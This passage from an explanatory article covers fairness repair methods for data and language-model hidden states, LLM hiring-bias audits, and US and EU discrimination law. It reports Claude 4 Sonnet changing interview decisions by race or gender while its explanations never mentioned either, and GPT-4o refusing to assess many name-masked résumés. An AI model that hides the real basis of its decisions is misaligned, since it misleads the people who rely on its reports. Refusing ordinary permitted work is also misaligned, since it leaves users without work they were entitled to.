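A separate repair is fitted for each level of education, to remove differences between men and women with the same education while leaving differences in education alone.

They tested the method on artificial data, with 500 labeled cases and an archive of 5,000, and on the US income data, with 10,000 labeled cases and an archive of 35,222. They measured how much the groups' distributions differed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Their absolute figures look unreliable, because they report 6 to 7 for the artificial data, where the exact value is 0.5. The table therefore gives the share of the original difference that remained after repair.

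| Data | Column | Labeled sample | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | First | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial | Second | 1% | 7% |
| Income | Age | 31% | 57% |
| Income | Hours worked | 20% | 28% |

The repair worked less well on the archive in every row, and for age it removed less than half of the difference. Langbridge and colleagues suspect drift in the income data, because even before repair the groups differed only half as much in the archive as in the sample. Sample size may explain a little of the smaller difference, since the measured difference was also 12 to 16 percent lower in the archive for the artificial data, which had no drift.

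Sampling error affects small groups most. Suppose the labeled sample in the SAT example contains many men but only 25 women. Women's scores have a standard deviation of 100, so the average of 25 women is typically off by 20 points. The repair multiplies women's scores by 0.75, so the repaired averages for women and men still differ by about 15 points. The total variation distance between the groups is about 0.08, slightly more than the 0.075 that would guarantee a ratio of 0.8 at a selection rate of 0.3.

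One remedy is to collect more cases from the groups that need them. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) describes a stopping rule for this: add labeled cases to each subgroup until another case barely changes its estimated distribution. In simulations, the repair then worked about equally well whether a group made up half of the population or 2.5 percent. Without the rule, a sample of the same total size that mirrored the population gave worse repairs throughout. But the rule can be expensive, because if a subgroup is 2.5 percent of applicants and needs 400 labeled members, the employer must survey about 16,000 applicants at random to find them.

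The same paper shows that repairing a column that hardly needs it can make the column less fair. On the income data, Del Barrio and colleagues' repair, which moves each person to an average of their destinations, tripled the difference between men and women in capital losses. The two distributions were nearly identical beforehand, so even a small new difference was large by comparison. With the stopping rule, Langbridge and colleagues reduced the difference to 56 percent of the original on the sample and 30 percent on new data.

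Sampling error is a much bigger problem for hidden states, because it adds up over thousands of entries. Suppose two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, and a developer shifts one of them by a difference of means estimated from n sentences per class. On new data, the class averages will differ by the error in that estimate. If we rescale the states so that every direction has a variance of 1, the squared error is 2/n in each direction, or 2d/n in total for d entries. With 4,000 entries and 300 sentences per class, the averages are √(8,000/300) ≈ 5.2 standard deviations apart. The best linear probe would misclassify only about 0.5 percent of new states.

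An outsider would need many thousands of labeled states to find that probe, so a test on a small sample could easily miss it. The error matters less for steering because it points in a roughly random direction, which probably has little to do with toxicity. An edit fitted on a few hundred sentences can therefore still change what the model writes.

### New values and changing conditions

The employer could recompute the transport plan to include each new applicant, but the cost grows with the cube of the number of people. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the plan to new cases instead. If the fitted cases in a group have repaired values t₁, t₂ and so on, a new case x receives the tⱼ for which

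x · tⱼ − ψⱼ

is largest. The constants ψⱼ make sure that every fitted case keeps its own repaired value. A second step smooths the jumps between neighboring values. With a single feature, the result never reverses the order of two people in the same group, and the method keeps the equivalent property, called cyclical monotonicity, when there are several.

A new case can never get a repaired score outside the range of those in the fitted sample. An applicant who scores higher than everyone in that sample gets the same repaired score as its top scorer. This is safe, but it erases the differences among these exceptional applicants.

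When suppressing a concept, Activation Transport does not edit values outside the range it was fitted on. Rodríguez and colleagues expect its linear maps to be least accurate at the extremes, where there are few examples.

If the new text resembles the old, a value falls outside the range of n examples with probability 2/(n + 1). With 400 sentences, that is about one time in 200, or about 20 of the 4,000 values at a layer. The number is probably higher, because the repair was fitted on averages over whole sentences, and values at single positions vary more. The rule prevents wild edits, but it also leaves the most extreme values unedited, and these may matter most for toxicity.

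Drift is harder to handle because the new values may all look ordinary. Suppose men's average SAT score rises from 400 to 450 after the employer has fitted the repair. The repair multiplies differences between men by 1.5, so their repaired average rises by 75 points, to one standard deviation above the women's. Langbridge et al. and De-Diego et al. both assume that drift does not happen.

Changing the wording of a prompt can be enough to make a repair to a language model less effective. Karvonen and Marks describe a 2025 experiment in which Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan erased information about race from two small models. The edit roughly halved racial bias but generalized poorly to prompts with a different template.

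### When nobody knows the group

Feldman and colleagues' repair and the smooth interpolation both require each new person's group label. Langbridge and colleagues assume that the labels in the archive are known or can be estimated accurately, although they acknowledge that organizations usually don't record protected attributes.

Repairing a score with the wrong group label can be worse than not repairing it. The woman who scored 750 should receive 625. If the employer's records list her as a man, the men's formula gives her 475 + 1.5 × (750 − 400) = 1,000, a score almost nobody else has.

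Steering methods that use a detector in place of the label, such as Singh and colleagues' method, have a similar problem. Suppose the detector misses a share m of toxic states and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, and the edit shifts every flagged state by v, the difference of means.

- The toxic average moves by (1 − m)v.
- The clean average moves by fv, in the same direction.
- The averages end up (m + f)v apart.

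The remaining share of the original gap is therefore m + f, twice the detector's balanced error rate. Singh and colleagues' gender detector was 96.8 percent accurate. If it erred equally often on men and women, about 6.4 percent of the gap would remain, and the states would not be linearly guarded.

When a concept is rare, most of the edits change states that don't contain it. If one state in 1,000 is toxic and the detector errs on 3.2 percent of each class, it flags about one toxic state for every 32 clean ones. The developer can raise the threshold so that fewer clean states are edited, but then the detector misses more toxic ones.

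LEACE and the midpoint edit of Karvonen and Marks avoid these errors by applying one formula to everyone. Whatever the data, such an edit also can't make two groups easier to tell apart, because anyone with the original data could have applied the same formula before guessing the group. Group-specific maps lack this guarantee, so a repair can triple the difference in capital losses, and a badly estimated shift can separate two classes that once overlapped.

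Because the single formula can't use the group label, it also keeps less of the other information than Belrose and colleagues' version of LEACE for known labels. An employer might try to fill in the missing labels by guessing each applicant's sex, but that carries a legal risk discussed below.

### Subgroups

A repair for race and a repair for sex can each succeed and still leave Black women worse off than Black men and white women. Suppose a company has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and calls back every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. The callback rate is 50 percent for each race and each sex, so both comparisons show parity. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

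Hidden states can contain the same pattern. Suppose one number in a hidden state is 1 for Black men and white women and −1 for the other two subgroups. Its average is zero for each race and each sex, so LEACE would not remove it if fitted for race and then for sex. A linear probe trained to recognize Black men and white women would detect it. Fitting LEACE with four labels, one for each subgroup, would remove it but would erase up to three directions instead of two.

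This remedy soon leaves too little data in each subgroup. Five yes-or-no attributes create 32 subgroups, so a sample of 500 has fewer than 16 people in each on average. Langbridge and colleagues call this dilution. The employer has to either choose which intersections to protect or collect far more labels.

Audits of unedited models suggest that the intersections of ethnicity and gender matter. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymized résumés written for Singapore. Languages helped the models infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favored résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men over those that suggested Malay or Indian women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites Wilson and Caliskan's earlier audit of a résumé retrieval system. The system favored white-associated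 names in 85 percent of comparisons, and Black men fared worst.

Evidence on edited models is missing. Karvonen and Marks edit race and gender together but measure bias for each separately, and they leave intersections to future research. Their results therefore can't rule out a gap between intersectional groups that cancels out when bias is averaged by race or by gender.

### Columns, positions and layers outside the edit

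Even after a perfect repair of one column, the full dataset is at least as revealing as its most revealing unrepaired column. Langbridge and colleagues repaired only age and hours in the income data. They left the categorical columns unrepaired, including one that records whether a person is a "husband" or a "wife". Their results show that age and hours can be repaired, but a program trained on the full dataset could still identify most married people's sex.

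De-Diego and colleagues tested their method on the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, and repaired only the amount of credit. They trained three kinds of classifier on the repaired column together with the unrepaired ones. Accuracy hardly changed, and the ratio of selection rates improved for at least one of the three classifiers. This mixed result is unsurprising, since the classifiers could still use every other column that varies with age.

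In a language model, the unrepaired columns correspond to the hidden states at other positions. Erasing gender from the hidden states at an applicant's name achieves little if "she" appears later in the text, so an edit has to cover every position that could encode the concept.

Later layers can also rebuild a concept from information an edit leaves behind. LEACE does not change the two test scores, whose correlation is +0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. If the next layer computes something close to their product, its average will be about 0.8 in the first group and −0.8 in the second. A linear probe can then identify the group from that layer, although it could not from the layer before.

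*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found a related pattern in models that judged mortgage applications. The models' decisions were about equal across demographic groups, but the differences between the groups' hidden states grew from layer to layer. Steering sometimes had little effect in later layers, especially in Google's Gemma 3. If a developer edits only an early layer, the differences may therefore return in later layers, while editing only a late layer may have no effect.

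Rodríguez and colleagues found that, when editing every layer, fitting the edits one layer after another controlled the output better than fitting them all on the unedited model.

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that concepts erased from image generators also often returned after a small amount of further training, so a developer should test an edited model again after every update.

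### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks's hiring study is the most direct test of whether an edit to hidden states works on cases unlike those used to fit it. It also shows that a simple test of bias can mislead. Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and asked whether to interview the applicant. They changed only the names and other signs of race and gender, and measured the difference in interview rates. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results across the four.

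With short, generic prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps were below about 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favor of Black applicants. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

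Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over white applicants and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The explanations did not reveal it. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its explanations never gave either as a reason.

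The researchers then applied the midpoint edit to the four open models. They used a separate set of short, artificial scenarios to find the directions for race and gender, and edited every position at every layer. In the realistic settings, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, although the artificial scenarios had signaled race in other ways.

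This is strong evidence that the edit generalizes, at least for these models and attributes. However, in early trials, setting the position along each direction to zero instead of to the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The table shows the side effects of the midpoint edit. MMLU is the test of general knowledge used above, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting.

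| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the last row. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower rate would raise the average by only 6 points, and it rose by 13.5. The edit evidently made this model less selective in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points, so testing there would have missed this side effect too.

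The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, which a real screening system would have. With those descriptions, the models might rely less on an applicant's apparent race or gender, or they might respond to other details in ways the study didn't test.

### Audits since 2025

Several audits from 2026 found bias in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks did, but none repeated the internal edit. The evidence that the edit works still comes from the original four models.

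The largest audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 points more often. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favored women. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

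These gaps are much smaller than the 11 points Karvonen and Marks found, but the prompts were also simpler. Gao and colleagues gave the models the employer's name, the job title and the location, but no description of the company's culture and no instruction to be selective. A model with no gap in their test could still show one in a more realistic setting.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that six models did not mention in their reasoning. All 22 gender biases it detected favored women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favored minorities. It hypothesizes that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases.

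Removing names is simpler than editing hidden states, and it works on commercial models whose internals an employer can't reach. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Across five models, women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to assess 42 percent of the résumés once the names were masked.

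The edit was almost certain to succeed, however, because names were the only difference between the men's and women's résumés. Real résumés contain other clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that hobbies and languages were enough to produce gaps after anonymization. Those gaps favored men from two of the four ethnic groups, while the Japanese and American tests mostly found a preference for women. An edit that always pushed decisions toward men, to offset the American pattern, would widen the Singapore gaps. The midpoint edit doesn't depend on which group the model favors, but nobody has reported testing it on résumés like these.

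## Whether adjusting data by group is itself discrimination

To repair a score by rank, an employer looks up each applicant's sex or race and applies a different formula to each group. The employer might do this to avoid disparate impact on one group. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on job discrimination, also forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Lawyers disagree about whether repairing scores to avoid disparate impact is itself disparate treatment.

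### Griggs and the 80 percent guideline

The Supreme Court created disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electric company, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion critical of the doctrine from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts that the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the requirements disqualified Black workers at a higher rate and neither was significantly related to job performance.

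Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

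The 80 percent guideline matters only at the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, but they can also act on smaller differences or disregard larger ones that involve few people. Courts don't have to follow the guideline.

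This flexibility makes sense. If a company interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If it interviews 50 percent of 10,000 men and 45 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is about seven standard errors.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of disparate impact ignores statistical significance and the wider pool of potential applicants. They also note that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, since business necessity can excuse it. Full repair does not check for business necessity. It would equalize scores on both a welding test for welders and Duke Power's intelligence test, so it also removes disparities that an employer may lawfully keep.

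### Ricci v. DeStefano

The firefighters' exam that Feldman and colleagues used in their experiments led to the best-known conflict between the two rules. New Haven, Connecticut, gave the exam in 2003 to decide promotions, and no Black candidate would have been promoted based on the results. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

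In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that an employer may take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Unequal results were not enough, and the city lacked strong evidence either that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

The majority reasoned that because Title VII already bars employers from rescoring a test by race, they can't go further and throw out the whole test to get a better racial balance. But the Court also said that an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to every group. Much of the later argument about fairness methods is about whether they are more like designing a test or changing its results.

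### Test scores converted within groups

The ban on rescoring was a response to a practice very similar to data repair. State employment offices used a federal test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, when referring job seekers to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than others, so referring only the highest scorers would have excluded many of them. In the 1980s the US Employment Service promoted a remedy, often called race-norming, in which offices compared each applicant only with others of the same group.

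| Step | Employment offices | Quantile repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record whether the applicant is Black, Hispanic or other | Record the applicant's group |
| 2 | Find the score's percentile within that group | Find the score's rank within that group, F(x) |
| 3 | Report the percentile | Report the score at that rank in the common distribution, Q(F(x)) |
| 4 | Refer the applicants with the highest percentiles | Let a program choose applicants by their repaired scores |

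The third step differs only in scale. Suppose the common distribution spreads scores evenly from 0 to 100. Its quantile function is Q(u) = 100u, so the repaired score is 100 × F(x), which is the percentile within the group. Within-group scoring is therefore full repair with a uniform target. In the SAT example, the man with 500 and the woman with 750 would both get a percentile of about 98 instead of a score of 625. An employer who selects from the top down would pick the same people on either scale.

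The employment offices took their percentiles from large reference samples, while repair takes them from the dataset itself. The offices also converted only test scores, while repair changes every column, and the repaired data may then be used to train a program. Repair is therefore broader than the old practice, but it depends no less on each applicant's group.

In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the offices keep adjusting scores. The committee estimated that the test's correlation with job performance was only about 0.3. If one prediction line fits everyone, a gap of one standard deviation in scores predicts a gap of only 0.3 standard deviations in performance. Choosing strictly by score would therefore exclude many members of the lower-scoring group who would have done the job well. The same arithmetic is an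 argument against within-group scoring, which removes the whole gap, including the part that predicts performance.

Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer choosing or referring people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

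Repairing a test score is, in effect, also a way of using different cut-offs. Suppose an employer repairs the SAT scores and calls back everyone with at least 600. Solving the two repair formulas for the original scores gives these cut-offs:

- men: 400 + (600 − 475)/1.5 ≈ 483
- women: 550 + (600 − 475)/0.75 ≈ 717

The repair gives both groups a callback rate of just under 5 percent by requiring 234 more points from women than from men.

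The ban may not cover all of a repaired dataset. A column for years of experience is not obviously a test, and its list of attributes omits age, which Feldman and colleagues used for the German credit data. The ban also does not apply to lending, although *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that different credit-score cut-offs by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

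An employer also has some freedom to adjust how a test is scored if it scores everyone alike. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld a New York county's police exam. The county had chosen which sections to count after candidates took the exam, partly to reduce racial disparities. The court accepted this because the same sections counted for every candidate.

### The argument that repair is disparate treatment

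Where the 1991 ban does not apply, an applicant who loses a job because of data repair would have to rely on the general rule against disparate treatment.

1. *The repaired score depends on the applicant's group.* A man and a woman who both score 550 get 700 and 475.
2. *The employer decides by the repaired score.* With a cut-off of 600, the man gets a callback and the woman doesn't. If the records had listed her as a man, she would have gotten one.
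3. *A decision that would have been different if the applicant had been of the other sex is disparate treatment, even if the motive is good.*
4. *No exception applies.*

The first premise is true of every repair that uses group ranks, including partial repair. Halfway geometric repair gives the man 625 and the woman 512.5, so they still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

An employer could avoid the second premise by repairing only the data used to train the program and leaving new applicants' scores unchanged. But the employer would then lose the guarantee of equal selection rates, which covers only decisions based on repaired scores.

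The case law that Ho and Xiang review strongly supports the third premise. The Supreme Court ruled that a pension plan could not charge women more than men, although women in the relevant population lived about five years longer. The Court also rejected a Seattle school district's use of race as a tiebreaker to bring schools closer to the district's overall racial balance, even though the tiebreaker favored whichever group was underrepresented. A defender of repair therefore can't rely on its good purpose or on the fact that it moves both groups toward the middle.

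Repair is no easier to defend if it disadvantages only members of a majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives majority and minority plaintiffs the same protection from disparate treatment.

That leaves the fourth premise. *Ricci* allows an exception for an employer with strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case, and older cases allow some voluntary affirmative action. Neither would protect an employer who repaired every column simply because the groups differed, but either might protect one who had investigated why they differed.

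### Using the attribute only in training

Some fairness methods try to avoid the problem by using a protected attribute, such as sex, to train a program but not to make decisions. The finished program applies one rule to everyone without being given anyone's sex. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods "disparate learning processes" and argues that the difference between using the attribute in training and using it in decisions is often only a formality.

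Suppose some function g can recover sex exactly from the other columns, x. Then a program can replace any rule f(x, sex) that uses sex openly with f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without a column for sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that the second rule should be no less legally suspect than the first.

More often, the other columns reveal sex only in part. The method then favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group. In an invented example, past employers hired on experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of experience compared with 11 for men. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to the job, but women tended to have longer hair. The researchers trained a program with a method designed to equalize hiring rates, and the program equalized them by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom past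 employers would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men with too little experience. The paper's formulas give men the longer hair, which must be a mistake, because the results only make sense if women have it.

The researchers found a milder version in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other, so they simulated bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The method then rejected 43 test applicants whom an ordinary program admitted. Five of them were women, whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

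Lipton and colleagues also prove that using a separate cut-off for each group is at least as accurate as any rule that ignores group membership and selects the same share of each group.

1. If a person has a chance p of a good outcome, selecting that person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1.
2. Once the share to select in each group is fixed, accuracy is highest when the program selects the people with the highest p in each group. This amounts to one cut-off per group.
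3. A rule that ignores the group can at best make the same choices. Otherwise, it replaces someone with a higher p by someone from the same group with a lower p.

They compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The protected attribute was sex for the income and credit datasets and marital status for the rest. The ratio is between the groups' selection rates, and the last column shows the ratio that separate cut-offs achieved at the same accuracy as the training-only method.

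| Dataset | Ratio, ordinary program | Ratio, training-only method | Accuracy, ordinary → training-only | Ratio, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 85% → 85% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 89% → 89% | 100.3% |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 82% → 74% | 100.0% |
| Employee turnover | 65% | 69% | 87% → 86% | 100.4% |
| Customer turnover | 49% | 84% | 80% → 79% | 100.2% |

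Separate cut-offs did much better on four of the datasets, and both approaches roughly equalized the rates on the marketing data. The experiment tested only one training-only method, which uses an approximation and made both measures worse on the credit data. The proof, however, applies to all training-only methods.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) also argues that equalizing admissions in this way creates bad incentives. It favors applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning, so it penalizes women who enter the fields where they are rarest.

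Feldman and colleagues' repair needs each new applicant's group, so it is not a training-only method. It has the advantages of separate cut-offs, because it keeps the order of people within each group and doesn't reward them for resembling the other group. For a single test score, it is equivalent to setting a separate cut-off for each group. Using each applicant's group therefore makes repair fairer to individuals, but it is also what most exposes repair to a claim of disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues describe the legal status of separate cut-offs as debated, and call the practice "treatment disparity" to distinguish it from the legal term "disparate treatment".

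### Four defenses

Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* is narrower than many computer scientists fear, because New Haven took away results that particular people had already earned. If an employer finds that its program disadvantages a group and changes it for future applicants, no one loses anything they were entitled to. Ho and Xiang similarly report that the firefighters had spent months preparing for one exam, while a company may revise a program continually. They also point out that the Court did not object when New Haven's test designer deliberately included extra minority firefighters in the research for the exam.

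Kim argued in a 2022 article, *Race-Aware Algorithms*, that taking race into account to remove a bias is not always the same as preferring a group. The argument is convincing for steps such as collecting better data or dropping a misleading column, but much less so for repair by rank, which looks up every applicant's group for as long as the employer uses it.

Deborah Hellman, another law professor, defended a different use of race in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). A program may need data on a person's group to interpret other information about that person, and she argued that the law does not always forbid using it this way. Ho and Xiang give a hypothetical example in which a technology company predicts job performance partly from the number of elective computer science courses that applicants took. Minority students felt alienated in those courses and took fewer of them, so the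 number predicts performance well for majority applicants but hardly at all for minority applicants. Giving the number less weight for minority applicants makes the predictions more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer.

Hellman's argument doesn't easily extend to repair. Repair uses group membership to make distributions match, and it changes a column in the same way whether or not the column predicts equally well for both groups. In the example, it would raise minority applicants' course counts but still treat the counts as equally informative for everyone.

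*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) takes the more cautious view that the best defense under Title VII is to treat a fairness method as a voluntary affirmative-action plan. The Supreme Court allowed such plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The employer must show a "manifest imbalance" in its workforce, and the plan must be temporary and not unnecessarily harm other workers. An employer could design a repair to meet these conditions, for example by ending it once the workforce is balanced. But an employer using this defense concedes that the repair takes race or sex into account, and the defense would not obviously override the specific ban on adjusting test scores.

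Ho and Xiang concede even more, since they expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, including methods that transform test scores until gender differences disappear. They write mainly about government bodies, to which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies directly. Their closest precedent is *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150.

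They think a court is highly unlikely to excuse a program just because race is one of its many inputs, since Michigan's system also had many other factors. They also see a risk in replacing race with proxies, because a court might treat the proxies as race itself.

Their solution comes from cases on government contracts, in which courts have allowed explicit numerical preferences if the government had strong evidence of discrimination it had played a part in and kept the remedy in proportion. The same requirements would limit λ, the amount of repair. Suppose two groups' performance ratings differ by 15 points on average, and an employer can trace 3 of those points to its own past discrimination. Geometric repair with λ = 0.2 would remove those 3 points and leave the other 12.

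This is the only one of the four defenses that gives a legal reason for choosing a particular amount of repair. It also shows how little repair the law might allow. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that many disparities come from schools, other employers or society in general, and that an organization could not correct these under their approach. They also warn that the case law could change.

### How repair researchers treat the question

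Feldman and colleagues remark that their method resembles selection practices that have come under legal scrutiny, but they do not resolve whether it is lawful. In their setup, an employer called Alice may not use the protected attribute in her decisions and claims to use only the other columns, while an auditor called Bob checks the data. Repair makes those other columns depend on the protected attribute. If Alice uses them, she no longer ignores the attribute in any meaningful sense, even though her program never receives it. Feldman and colleagues argue that, after *Griggs*, it doesn't matter whether Alice uses the attribute or proxies with the same effect. That reasoning helps Bob detect disparate impact, but a rejected applicant could also use it to challenge the repair.

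*Hiring by Algorithm* (2016), which three of the paper's five authors wrote with the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, argues that repair is compatible with *Ricci* because it happens before the employer makes any decision, so nobody loses a result. It also proposes that the law should require repair. It adds that repair could help workers at the third step of a disparate-impact case, because a program trained on repaired data is an equally effective alternative if it is just as accurate as the original.

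The argument about timing addresses only one part of *Ricci*. An applicant whose score falls from 550 to 475 because she is a woman still receives different treatment, even if she never sees the higher score. The 1991 ban has no exception for adjustments made before a decision, and the within-group percentiles it prohibited were also calculated before employers chose anyone. The argument about alternatives is stronger when repair reduces accuracy only slightly, but it works only if repair is lawful.

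*Matching Code and Law* (2017), which combines optimal transport with legal analysis, leaves more of the decision to the user. Its method moves scores part of the way to the barycenter, as geometric repair does, and the user chooses how far based on the extent to which they believe the differences between groups come from discrimination. Like Ho and Xiang's approach, this ties the amount of repair to its justification, but a belief about society is much weaker legal support than evidence about a particular employer.

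### US law in late 2026

Most of these defenses predate *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case did not involve Title VII, and it left open the use of race to remedy specific, identified past discrimination that violated the law. Ho and Xiang proposed a similar justification, so their defense holds up better after the ruling than any that depends on the value of diversity.

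The federal government has also turned against disparate-impact liability. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, directs agencies to eliminate such liability as far as possible. Several agencies have acted since then.

- *Federal funding:* In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money.
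- *Housing:* In January 2026 HUD (2026), the Department of Housing and Urban Development, proposed to remove the disparate-impact rules it had adopted in 2013. It would leave the question to the courts.
- *Lending:* The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it deletes every reference to disparate impact and restricts special credit programs, but courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation.
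- *Employment:* On June 30, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to rescind its guidance on affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse *Weber* and *Johnson*, on which Bent's defense relies.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued one.

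The Office of Legal Counsel gave the legal reasoning behind the changes in employment in its opinion of June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. The Office reads Title VII as treating disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. The employer in the SAT example would therefore have almost no reason under federal law to repair the scores.

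The opinion also threatens the milder methods that Kim defends, because it treats even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if the step's purpose is to change the racial balance. The point is far from settled. The opinion relies partly on a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito in a case the Supreme Court declined to hear, and the decision in *Hayden* supports the opposite view.

An executive-branch opinion cannot change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available. In September 2026, NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organization, welcomed guidance from 14 state attorneys general, who said they would continue to enforce federal and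 state civil rights protections.

A US employer can therefore still lose a disparate-impact case, but the federal government is less likely to bring one. Adjusting scores by group is no less risky than before, and the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores this way is still in force.

### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. EU law sets no fixed ratio like the 80 percent guideline for identifying indirect discrimination.

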